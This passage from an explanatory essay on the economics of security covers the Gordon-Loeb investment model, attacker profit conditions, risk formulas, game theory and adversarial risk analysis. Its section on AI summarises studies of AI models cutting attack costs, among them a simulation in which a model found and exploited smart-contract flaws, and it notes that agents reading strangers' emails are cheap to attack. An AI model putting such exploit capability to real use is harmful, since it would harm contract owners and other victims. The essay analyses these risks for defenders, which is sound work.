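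Defenders can use decoys to exploit the attacker's difficulty in picking profitable targets. Suppose one in 20 bank accounts on an attacker's list is profitable, just enough for the attack to break even. If the bank adds an equal number of convincing fake accounts to the list, the success rate falls to one in 40 and the attack loses money, even though the real accounts are no harder to enter.

### How much to spend on defence

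Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a company that has to decide how much to spend on protecting some information. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. If the company spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v). L is the potential loss, meaning the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. A company that cares only about its average costs should choose z to minimise:

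S(z, v) × L + z

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. To get a figure, the company needs a formula for S. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is:

S(z, v) = v / (1 + az)

The number a measures how effective spending is, and spending 1/a dollars halves the chance of a breach. The last dollar reduces the expected loss by avL / (1 + az)². Setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount to spend:

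z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best amount is zero.

Suppose v is 0.6 and L is $1 million, so the expected loss without spending is $600,000. If a is 0.00001, the company should spend about $145,000, which reduces the chance of a breach from 60% to 24.5%. Stronger attackers may make each dollar of defence less effective, which would lower a.

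| Value of a | Spending that halves the breach probability | Best spending | Breach probability | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $10,000 | $67,000 | 7.7% | $145,000 |
| 0.00001 | $100,000 | $145,000 | 24.5% | $390,000 |
| 0.000005 | $200,000 | $146,000 | 34.6% | $493,000 |
| 0.0000025 | $400,000 | $90,000 | 49.0% | $580,000 |
| 0.000001 | $1 million | $0 | 60% | $600,000 |

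If attackers become strong enough to halve a from 0.00001 to 0.000005, the best amount to spend rises only from $145,000 to $146,000, but the breach probability rises by ten percentage points. When a is 0.000001, the first dollar spent saves only 60 cents, so the company should spend nothing and accept the risk. A steady or falling security budget may therefore be sensible even when the danger is growing, so it is not evidence that the danger is small.

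The model needs a value for *a*, which is hard to measure. A company that believes *a* is 0.00001 when it is really 0.000001 will spend $145,000 and reduce the breach probability only from 60% to 52%. Gordon and Loeb also acknowledge that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or of its success.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

With the formula above, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of formulas, which include this one, the best spending is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The 37% applies to the loss the company would expect without further spending, here $600,000, not to the value of the information.

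In one of these families, very vulnerable information is especially expensive to protect, so the best spending first rises and then falls as the information's vulnerability, v, increases. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 10% and 70%. They compare the most vulnerable information to a company's plan to sell part of its business when so many people know about the plan that guarding against leaks would cost more than it was worth.

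For their proof, Gordon and Loeb assume that extra spending always helps but with diminishing returns, that no amount buys perfect security, and that protection has no fixed initial cost. They also assume that the company is indifferent between a certain loss of $50,000 and a 5% chance of losing $1 million. They therefore exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of many national assets. A company that a single breach could bankrupt has good reason to spend more than the optimum in their model.

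They left open whether 37% was a limit for every formula that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, shows that it is not, starting with defences that become perfect at some price b:

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)ᵏ for spending up to b, and 0 above it

When k is just above 2, the best spending can be almost 50% of the expected loss. Willemson explains how to change the formula above that spending level so that it meets all the original assumptions, including the one that rules out perfect security. If one smoothness condition is relaxed, k can be close to 1 and the best spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. The breach probability then falls almost in a straight line as spending rises. For example, if spending $590,000 would remove an expected loss of $600,000 at a steady rate, each dollar would save about $1.02, so the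 company should spend the whole amount, or about 98% of the expected loss.

Kjell Hausken had already found exceptions by changing the assumptions further, for example by letting the benefits of spending accelerate before they diminish. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to many other formulas. The rule is a useful check on an extravagant budget, but a company cannot be sure the rule applies to it unless it knows how its own risk falls with spending.

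The original model also leaves out the harm that a breach does to other organisations and individuals, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds. Suppose a breach at the company in the example would also cost its customers $2 million. With a at 0.00001, spending $324,000 would minimise the combined costs to the company and its customers, and would reduce the breach probability to 14.1%. The company still minimises its own costs by spending $145,000, and its customers bear most of the remaining risk. Liability or regulation could make the company take account of their losses, but the model does not show which would do so at lower cost.

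### When attackers respond to the defence

Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as fixed, although the profit condition implies that a better defence can deter attackers. Suppose the company's information is worth $100,000 to thieves, and an attempt costs them $20,000. They will attack only if their chance of success is above 20%. If a is 0.00001, the company can reduce that chance to 20% by spending $200,000. If it spends slightly more, nobody attacks, and its total cost is about $200,000. Under the earlier recommendation, it would spend $145,000 and still expect to lose $245,000 to attacks.

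If an attempt costs thieves only $15,000, the company must spend $300,000 to deter them, which is half of the original expected loss. This is still less than the $390,000 total without deterrence, so attackers who respond to the defence are another exception to the 37% rule. Once an attempt costs less than about $12,200, deterrence costs more than it saves, and the company should return to spending $145,000 and accept a 24.5% chance of a breach. A small fall in the attacker's cost can therefore make it sensible to spend much less on defence at the point where attacks begin.

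The calculation works only for attackers who want money. Herley describes an attack on the journalist Mat Honan, in which the attackers spent several hours taking over Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several devices. Honan thought they could easily have gone on to steal money, but Herley thinks this would have been hard. A profit calculation would probably have classed Honan as safe, even though he was attacked. Schechter and Smith likewise restrict their model to thieves and exclude terrorists, who may accept a financial loss.

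In principle, a defender could put a price on what a political attacker wants and use the same condition. However, that price might be $10,000 or $10 million, and whether the attack is deterred depends on which. Cost still limits who can attack, even when the attacker doesn't need to make a profit. If an attack costs $20,000, a person with only $1,000 cannot carry it out, however strong their motive. The defender needs other evidence about people's aims to judge which of those who can afford the attack will attempt it.

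### How AI changes the costs

Much of the safety of weak systems comes from the high cost of human effort, which AI could lower. A 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap*, describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. If that cost is $20,000 and each victim yields $10, an attacker needs more than 2,000 victims to make a profit. If the cost falls to $200, the attacker needs just over 20. Attackers who once had to look for flaws in software with millions of users could then attack thousands of obscure programs.

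AI could also research each victim individually. Herley counted attacks that rely on personal knowledge as expensive because a person had to do the research. But cheaper research will not make every such attack profitable. In the example of the dogs' names, the research would have to cost less than a hundredth of a cent per customer, even with no competing attackers. AI would help attackers more against people whose accounts hold more money or whose carelessness is easier to see.

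Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that tests should examine how much AI reduces the cost of each stage of an attack, especially the stages that have held attackers back. They identified common patterns of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then designed tests for the difficult stages. Suppose an attack costs $20,000, of which $18,000 is spent on developing a way in and $2,000 on everything else. AI that does everything else for free reduces the total by only 10%, whereas AI that cuts the development cost by 90% reduces it by 81%. AI that performs impressively on an easy stage may therefore have little effect on who can afford to attack.

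*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), published by Anthropic, measures both the cost of attacks and their earnings in dollars. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. It found two new flaws and produced attacks that would have earned $3,694. Using the model cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so the profit would have been $218.

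The profit was small but very sensitive to the fees. If the fees halved and the gains stayed the same, the profit would be $1,956, about nine times as much. The same study found that the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. Competition would reduce the profit. If ten attackers ran the same search and found the same two flaws, each would earn an average of $369 and lose more than $3,000 after fees. Developers could also run the search themselves before putting any money into a contract.

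Smart contracts are unusually good targets because breaking one can yield money directly, whereas a thief who breaks into a company's network must still find something valuable and a way to profit from it. The $3,476 also leaves out the labour of setting up the search and the risk of arrest, and the $168 median cost of compromising AISI's Zero Energy network is similarly incomplete. These figures are good evidence that AI has made the technical part of some attacks cheap, but weaker evidence about how many attacks now make a profit.

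### Do most businesses need robust models?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies need not pay for machine-learning models that resist attack. Robust models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The paper compares an ordinary model that attacks always fool with a robust one that is wrong equally often with and without an attack. If a mistake costs the same in either case, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth using when:

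loss of accuracy < ordinary accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can do more damage than ordinary mistakes, which greatly increases the loss of accuracy that a defence can justify. A bank, for example, may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. Under their equation, a company could accept a loss of accuracy of up to 8.7 percentage points if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, and almost 48 points if it costs a hundred times as much. A company therefore needs to know both how often attacks will come and how much each would cost.

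Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to be rare because attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of subtly altering a scan. In one case, thieves used stolen photographs and faked video to fool a facial recognition system and defraud a Chinese government tax office of $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose requiring fingerprints or a cryptographic key, which involves no change to the model. This is often good advice, since a company wants to prevent fraud and doesn't care which part of the system prevents it.

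The claim that most attacks are improbable rests on limited evidence. The paper assigns a probability near zero to several types of attack, and states that these values are based partly on its authors' judgment. It also reviews eight published cases and finds that few needed a robust model, but such a review cannot include attacks that victims never noticed or reported. Like Gordon and Loeb's model, the equation treats the frequency of attack as fixed, although attackers may strike more often when they learn that a model is easy to fool.

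Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models many other businesses use. They also recommend robust models for products that attackers can take apart at home, such as antivirus software. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option as companies improve the rest of their security. Cheaper AI could speed this up by making models cheaper to attack, though it could also make other kinds of attack cheaper. Their case is strongest for a model that works inside a company on data that outsiders cannot influence, and weaker for an AI agent that reads emails from strangers, because anyone can send it an attack for almost nothing.

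## Estimating what an intelligent attacker will do

The profit condition predicts attacks only by people who want money. For other attackers, defenders often ask experts how likely an attack is and put the answer into a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If a port has a 2% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack would succeed half the time, and a successful attack would cost $100 million, the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $1 million a year. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency FEMA, calls multiplying these three factors "a widely used approach". Adversarial risk has no threat factor because it assumes the attacker is already there.

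Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in 2010. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes passages from their defence in order to argue against them. Ezell and colleagues considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities, in terrorism as in engineering, depend on what the person assigning them knows. An analyst who gives a group a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking is summarising incomplete knowledge of the group, just as an engineer who gives a pump a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing is summarising incomplete knowledge of the pump. Writing the numbers down also has a practical advantage. An official who divides a budget between ports and railways is comparing their risks either way, and written numbers are easier to criticise.

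This approach is still in official use. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) groups government agencies' methods under threat, vulnerability, consequences and strategy. The Department of Homeland Security listed probabilistic risk analysis as one of several methods it chooses from, depending on the request.

### Factors that move together

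Multiplying average threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the average loss only if the three factors vary independently. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula does not adjust for correlations between them.

Suppose a successful attack on either of two depots would cost $10 million, and each has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year. The north depot has the same guards every night, and an attack there would succeed 60% of the time. The south depot has guards on half of all nights, and an attack would succeed 10% of the time on guarded nights and 90% on unguarded ones, an average of 50%. Multiplying the chance of attack, the average success rate and the loss gives an annual risk of $600,000 for the north depot and $500,000 for the south. But attackers who watch the south depot will come on an unguarded night,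 so its true risk is $900,000, higher than the north depot's.

Vulnerability in the formula means the chance of success given that an attack occurs, which is 90% at the south depot. This number depends on how attackers choose their night, so an analyst can't get it by inspecting the depot. Brown and Cox give the example of an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some chosen level. A patient attacker waits longer and succeeds more often, so both threat and vulnerability depend on the attacker's patience, which does not appear in the formula.

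Cox also objects that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. If a city has two bridges, closing one may cause only delays because traffic can use the other. An analyst who scores each bridge separately will miss most of the loss from an attack on both. The scores also do not show how best to spend a defence budget. A $900,000 risk may be impossible to reduce, while a $10,000 fence might remove a $500,000 risk elsewhere.

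### Attackers who learn and respond

Defences can change how likely an attack is, but *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) observes that people often ignore this, even at the highest levels of national security.

Brown and Cox add that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker sees the list. The attacker might choose the third, expecting strong defences against the top two and finding the bottom two too difficult. The two attacks the experts considered most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, might pick whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true. Both attackers need to see or guess the ranking, so a government can reduce this problem by keeping its estimates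 secret.

Secrecy does not help in Brown and Cox's main example. An attacker can carry out plan A or plan B. Both sides know at first that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and the defences reduce the number of deaths but not the chance of success.

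With this information, plan B is the better choice for the attacker, which favours spending the whole defence on B. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, but not whether A would. There is a 60% chance that B would work, in which case the attacker chooses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack using A is 40% × 30%, or 12%.

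| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker cannot investigate B | Expected deaths if the attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B saves 540,000 lives in expectation whether or not the attacker can investigate. Splitting the budget saves 576,000 if the attacker can investigate and 480,000 if not. The experts' probabilities of success are the same in both cases, so the best defence depends on whether the attacker will learn something before acting.

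The attacker's aims also matter. If this attacker wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defences, spending the whole budget on B would lead to an attack on A, with 300,000 expected deaths. Splitting the budget would then be better even if the attacker could not investigate anything.

Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the attacker's research. They object to assigning a probability directly to the attack without accounting for what the attacker may learn first. In their example, a defender could estimate the chance r that the attacker is able to investigate B. Defending B then leads to 60,000 + 120,000r expected deaths, and splitting the budget leads to 120,000 + 24,000r. The two are equal when r is 62.5%, so a defender who thinks the chance is 30% should defend B, and one who thinks it is 80% should split the budget. The decision is harder for a defender who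 thinks r is somewhere between 55% and 70%, but the wrong choice in that range would add at most about 7,000 expected deaths.

Some research would not change the attacker's choice. If the attacker could only learn whether B's chance of success was 40% or 80%, and whether A's was 25% or 35%, they would choose B in every case, and the defender would be right to spend everything on protecting B.

If the attacker can fully investigate both plans, and the plans are independent, there is a 28% chance that neither would work and no attack takes place. The probability of an attack therefore falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack succeeds, so the expected deaths without any defence are 720,000, compared with 600,000 for an attacker who learns nothing. Brown and Cox describe the fully informed attacker as the case with the lowest risk to the defender, which is true of the probability of an attack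 but not of expected deaths.

The probability of an attack on A may be zero, 30% or 40%, depending on what the attacker can investigate. Brown and Cox call these possibilities an uncertainty set and recommend robust optimisation, which looks for a defence that does well across the whole set without assigning a probability to each member.

### When past data points the wrong way

Records of earlier attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender knows how often two types of attack succeeded but not who carried them out.

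| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A has the better overall record only because elite attackers nearly always used it. The defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that type A is the greater danger. If the defender blocks type A and the elite attackers switch to type B, their success rate could rise from 50% to 91%.

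The example shows that totals can hide what matters, but it doesn't explain why elite attackers chose type B only 11 times in 1,011 if they knew it worked so well. Perhaps type B attacks cost more, or opportunities for them are rare. If so, blocking type A would not push all the elite attackers into type B, and the defender would also need to know about those costs and opportunities.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) quote Ezell's objections that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot take account of information they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both replies are sound, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads people in practice.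 If attackers rarely know much more than analysts do, the formula could still be a reasonable rough guide.

The two sides also disagreed about how well anyone can forecast conflict. Ezell pointed to a US military forecasting programme with a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded with an evaluation of the programme, which found that crude models could nearly meet the standard by relying on what happened in the previous period. Suppose a country has one war in 100 months. A forecast that each month will be like the last is right about 98% of the time, but it misses both the start and the end of the war.

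### What game theory adds

Analysts can use game theory to calculate the probability of an attack from the attacker's aims and options, without asking experts for it directly. Suppose one depot holds $3 million, another holds $1 million, and a single guard can protect only one of them each night. A thief who picks the guarded depot gets nothing. If the guard always protected the same depot, the thief would rob the other one.

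The solution is for both to choose at random. If the guard protects the larger depot 75% of the time, the thief can expect $750,000 from either one. If the thief goes to the larger depot 25% of the time, the guard cannot reduce the expected loss by changing how often each depot is protected. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The thief usually attacks the less valuable depot because the guard is usually at the other.

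The usual theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims, options and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Suppose the guard assumes the thief wants money, but the thief only wants some documents in the smaller depot. The guard would predict a 25% chance of an attack on the larger depot, when the true chance is zero. The guard's random pattern still keeps the expected loss to $750,000, but a guard who understood the thief would stay at the smaller depot and lose nothing.

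John Harsanyi extended the theory to cover private information. Each player has a "type", known only to that player, that determines what the player wants and believes. However, both players must start from the same probabilities for the possible types, and must know that they do. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua find this unrealistic for terrorism, because it implies that the two sides have disclosed their beliefs about each other when both are trying to conceal them.

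*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists further complaints about game theory. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people do not behave as the theory prescribes. A game may have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them. Solutions for realistic games can be very hard to calculate. The theory also tends to recommend expensive protection, because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible. Banks and colleagues admit that none of these complaints is decisive and that game theorists have worked on all of them.

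### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua and others introduced in 2009, keeps the idea of working through the attacker's decision but drops common knowledge. It advises only the defender, who treats everything unknown about the attacker as a matter of probability. The procedure has five steps:

1. The defender states how good or bad each outcome would be, and estimates how likely each attack is to succeed against each defence.
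2. The defender lists the attacker's options and puts a probability distribution on each thing the attacker's choice depends on, such as how much the attacker values success, how likely the attacker thinks it is, and which defence the attacker expects.
3. A computer draws one value from each distribution, which gives one fully described attacker, and works out that attacker's best option.
4. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the estimated probability of that attack.
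5. The defender chooses the defence with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score for how good an outcome is.

In symbols, if K is the number of draws, the estimate is:

probability of attack a ≈ (number of draws in which a is the attacker's best option) / K

In adversarial risk analysis, each simulated attacker makes a definite choice, and the probabilities come from the defender's uncertainty about which simulated attacker is the real one. Rios and Rios Insua contrast this with an earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which uses a single best guess of the attacker's aims and beliefs and makes the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. If one plan were worth 60 to the attacker and another 40, that method would give them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But an attacker who held those values and wanted the best result would always choose the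 first plan. Adversarial risk analysis gives the second plan some probability only because the defender's guesses of 60 and 40 may be wrong.

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. The first is chance, such as whether an attack will succeed once both sides have acted. The second is uncertainty about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources. The third is uncertainty about how the attacker makes decisions, since an attacker might look for an equilibrium, follow a habit or choose at random. The division matters because experts on explosives can help with the first part, while experts on a particular group can help with the other two.

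### The air-marshal example

Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. Terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the government's choice. The best outcome for the government, with no marshals and no successful hijacking, has a utility of 100. With marshals and no successful hijacking, the utility is 80, because marshals are costly. A successful hijacking has a utility of 10 without marshals and zero with them. The government thinks an attempt would succeed 10% of the time against marshals and 80% of the time without them.

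| Defence | Expected utility if terrorists attempt a hijacking | Utility if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 72 | 80 |
| No marshals | 28 | 100 |

The missing number is the probability of an attempt. The government believes there is an 80% chance that it faces a Class I attacker and a 20% chance that it faces a Class II attacker, about whom it knows less. It thinks Class II attackers probably believe there is about a 75% chance that marshals are on board.

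The following two draws for Class II are invented, but their values lie within the ranges that Rios and Rios Insua use. In both, the attacker believes that a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time against marshals and 80% without them, so the overall chance of success is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 80%, or 27.5%. In the first draw, the attacker values success at 90 and doing nothing at 10. An attempt is worth 0.275 × 90, or about 25, so the attacker attempts the hijacking. In the second draw, the attacker values success at 60 and doing nothing at 30. An attempt is worth only 16.5, so the attacker does nothing.

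Ten thousand draws for each class gave an estimated 84% chance that a Class I attacker would attempt a hijacking and a 39% chance that a Class II attacker would. The combined probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 0.75. The expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them, so the government should use marshals.

Two simple calculations, added here to the original example and based on its published figures, suggest that this advice would hold even if the estimates were quite wrong. First, let q be the probability of an attempt. The expected utility is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without them, so marshals are the better choice whenever q is above about 0.31. The government does not need to know whether q is 0.6 or 0.9, and marshals would be the right choice even if every attacker belonged to Class II. Second, if q is 0.75, marshals remain the better choice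 as long as attackers beat them less than 57% of the time. The government's estimate of 10% could therefore be too low by a factor of five without changing the decision.

The advice is therefore much more reliable than the 75% estimate. But if marshals were cheaper or hijackings less harmful, the threshold would move, and the decision might depend on a number that nobody can estimate well.

The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot see the defence. If they could, the government would need a separate probability of attack for each option, since seeing marshals would probably deter some attempts and seeing none would encourage others. Rios and Rios Insua also work through this kind of problem, using the same steps except that each simulated attacker chooses a response to every possible defence.

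*Insider threat modeling* (2019) lists uses of adversarial risk analysis in piracy, counterterrorism, network routing and cybersecurity. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies it to filters that sort malicious items from innocent ones when attackers can disguise the malicious ones. Suppose a spam filter receives 800 innocent messages and 200 spam messages. Forty of the innocent messages share an ordinary wording, and so would two of the spam messages if spammers did not adapt. Spammers could reword another 80 to match. If the filter ignores this, it will estimate that a message with this wording has a 5% chance of being spam. With full common knowledge, the filter's designer would know exactly which messages the spammers had reworded. Adversarial risk analysis instead estimates the probability of rewording by simulating the spammers' decision. If that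 probability is 50%, about 42 spam messages and 40 innocent ones will have the wording, so the chance of spam is 51%.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter should block such messages when the probability of rewording is above 47.5% and deliver them when it is below. A small error in modelling the attacker would change this decision, unlike the one in the marshal example. But spam is so common that the filter's owner can soon check the estimate against real messages.

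### Where the nested reasoning stops

To predict the attacker, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do. That depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to do, and so on. Game theory avoids this regress by assuming common knowledge, but an analyst using adversarial risk analysis has to cut it off at some level.

In the marshal example, the government imagines how a Class I attacker would analyse the government's own decision. It needs to know what the attacker thinks the government believes about the chance of an attempt. It has no information on this, so it treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely and stops there. For a Class II attacker, the government stops one level earlier and directly estimates what the attacker expects.

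There is some evidence that a few levels are enough. Banks and colleagues report that, outside highly structured games such as chess, people rarely go beyond "level-2" thinking. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent's strategy, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. These findings come from studies of people in general, and an intelligence service that spends a year planning one operation might go further. A defender who assumed it would stop at level 2 would be predictable.

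Each extra level of reasoning requires more estimates, and the defender usually knows less about each one. Rios and Rios Insua therefore advise stopping when there is no more information to use, then varying the final assumption. If the recommended defence changes, the defender needs more intelligence before relying on that recommendation.

Another example shows how much can depend on the inner levels. A defender has secretly divided some resources equally between two sites, and the chance that an attack on a site fails equals the share of resources there. The attacker does not know the division but will see any transfer. If the attacker knew the division, the defender could do no better than leave it equal, and half of all attacks would fail. But the defender believes that the attacker probably thinks Site 1 has more. In the analysis, the defender does best by visibly moving 15% of the total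 from Site 1 to Site 2, which should reinforce that mistaken belief. Site 1 then has 35% and Site 2 has 65%, and the model gives a 94% chance that the attacker will choose Site 2.

If the model is right, attacks will fail about 63% of the time, 13 percentage points more than with an equal division. If the attacker has found out the true division and goes to Site 1, attacks will fail only 35% of the time, which is 15 points worse than with an equal division. The plan beats an equal division as long as the chance of an attack on Site 2 is above 50%. That threshold is well below 94%, but a single leak could push the chance below it by changing what every well-informed attacker did.

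A defender who isn't sure how the attacker reasons can assign a probability to each of several models of that reasoning, average their predictions, and update the probabilities as the attacker acts (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016, *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*). Suppose one model gives an 80% chance that the attacker will choose the most valuable target each time, another gives 20%, and the defender starts by considering them equally likely. After three attacks on the most valuable target, the first model has a probability of 98.5%. This works well if one of the models is roughly correct. If the attacker is following some third rule, such as testing the defences before switching to a different target, the defender will become almost certain of the wrong model before the switch.

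### Missing attacks and missing data

The simulated attacker can choose only from the options on the defender's list, which in the marshal example are to attempt a hijacking or do nothing. Suppose terrorists learned about the marshals and switched to putting a bomb in the cargo hold, which marshals could not prevent. If 75% of attackers did this, the bomb worked 60% of the time, and it did as much harm as a hijacking, the expected utility with marshals would fall from 74 to 44, below the 45.9 the government expects without them. Running more simulations of the original model would never reveal this, because each simulated attacker has the same two options.

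Records of real attacks can help fill in the list. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns AI models that anyone can download, describes the main frameworks that cybersecurity analysts use. MITRE's ATT&CK, for example, is a catalogue of tactics from real incidents. These frameworks all characterise attackers by what they have done, so they are a good source of options for a simulated attacker but leave out anything nobody has tried yet. The paper also finds that methods for evaluating AI systems have begun to account for how adversaries reason, though not yet systematically.

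Even with a complete list, it is hard to tell whether the probabilities are accurate. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 75% probability happen about 75% of the time, and checking this takes many events. If a forecaster gives each of 12 attacks a 75% probability and nine occur, the record matches the forecast exactly, but at least nine would also occur 7% of the time if each attack had only a 50% chance. For nuclear terrorism, there are almost no events to count. The National Academies identify the lack of direct experience as one of the main difficulties and recommend using scenarios and evidence from similar situations.

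Adversarial risk analysis still depends on expert judgment, which Brown and Cox distrust. They cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than random guessing would. Analysts using the method ask experts about the attacker's aims and beliefs instead of its actions. Those questions may be easier to answer, since a group may state its aims publicly while hiding its plans, and it is easier to see which answers matter. But the experts could be just as wrong about what a group wants, and a sophisticated calculation can make their guesses look more precise than they are.

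The assumption that attackers choose the best option by their own standards has some support. Rios and Rios Insua cite research suggesting that terrorists tend to use limited resources where they are likely to do significant damage. An analyst who doubts the assumption can use a different rule for how attackers choose. The amount of work required is a bigger obstacle. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) acknowledges that its method demands more analysis than standard methods, most of which rely on simple charts of likelihood against severity. In return, a company can test whether its chosen defences would still be best if its assumptions changed.

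### A simulated test

Simulation can show how much a defender gains from modelling an attacker when the model is roughly right. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a convoy crossing a city with 36 intersections. The convoy's commander earns a reward for reaching each new intersection and takes a penalty for each road, but has uncertain estimates of both. At every turn, an opponent who knows the true values can cut the reward at one neighbouring intersection by 30%. One type of opponent cuts the best neighbouring reward, while the other expects the commander to avoid the best intersection and usually cuts the second best.

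A commander who models the opponent starts without knowing its type and learns from the rewards as they arrive. Banks and colleagues tested every combination of opponent type, route-search method, and accuracy of the commander's estimates on 100 simulated cities, with and without a model of the opponent.

The average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Taking a real opponent into account raised the average reward by about five points, and wrongly assuming that there was an opponent lowered it by nearly five. On these figures, modelling an opponent raises the expected reward if the chance that one exists is more than about half. Modelling a real opponent recovered only around a seventh of the reward lost to it, so most of the loss came from the opponent's power to interfere, which better predictions could not reduce. When there was an opponent, errors of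 10% in either direction in the commander's estimates of costs and rewards made almost no difference.

The simulation favoured the method in three ways. The opponent was always one of the two types the commander had considered, the commander knew the size of each reduction, and the model included every possible way to ambush the convoy. A real insurgent could break all three conditions. The five-point gain therefore supports modelling attackers whom the defender already understands fairly well, but it provides little evidence about attackers outside the model.

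## Choosing a defence without probabilities

The methods in the previous section rely on a probability of attack, and sometimes a defender has no good basis for estimating one. A company might know what a very capable attacker could do to it but have no idea whether such an attacker will ever target it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, which can lead to different choices of defence from the same facts.

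Suppose a company has an asset worth $100 million and expects one attacker, who may be weak, medium or strong. The company can buy a light defence for $1 million or a heavy one for $10 million. It can also isolate the asset from all its networks, which costs $50 million, mostly because staff can no longer use the asset easily. The table gives the total loss in each case (the cost of the defence plus the damage the attacker does) in millions of dollars.

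| Defence | Cost | Loss, weak attacker | Loss, medium attacker | Loss, strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 3 | 40 | 100 |
| Heavy | 10 | 11 | 15 | 105 |
| Isolation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

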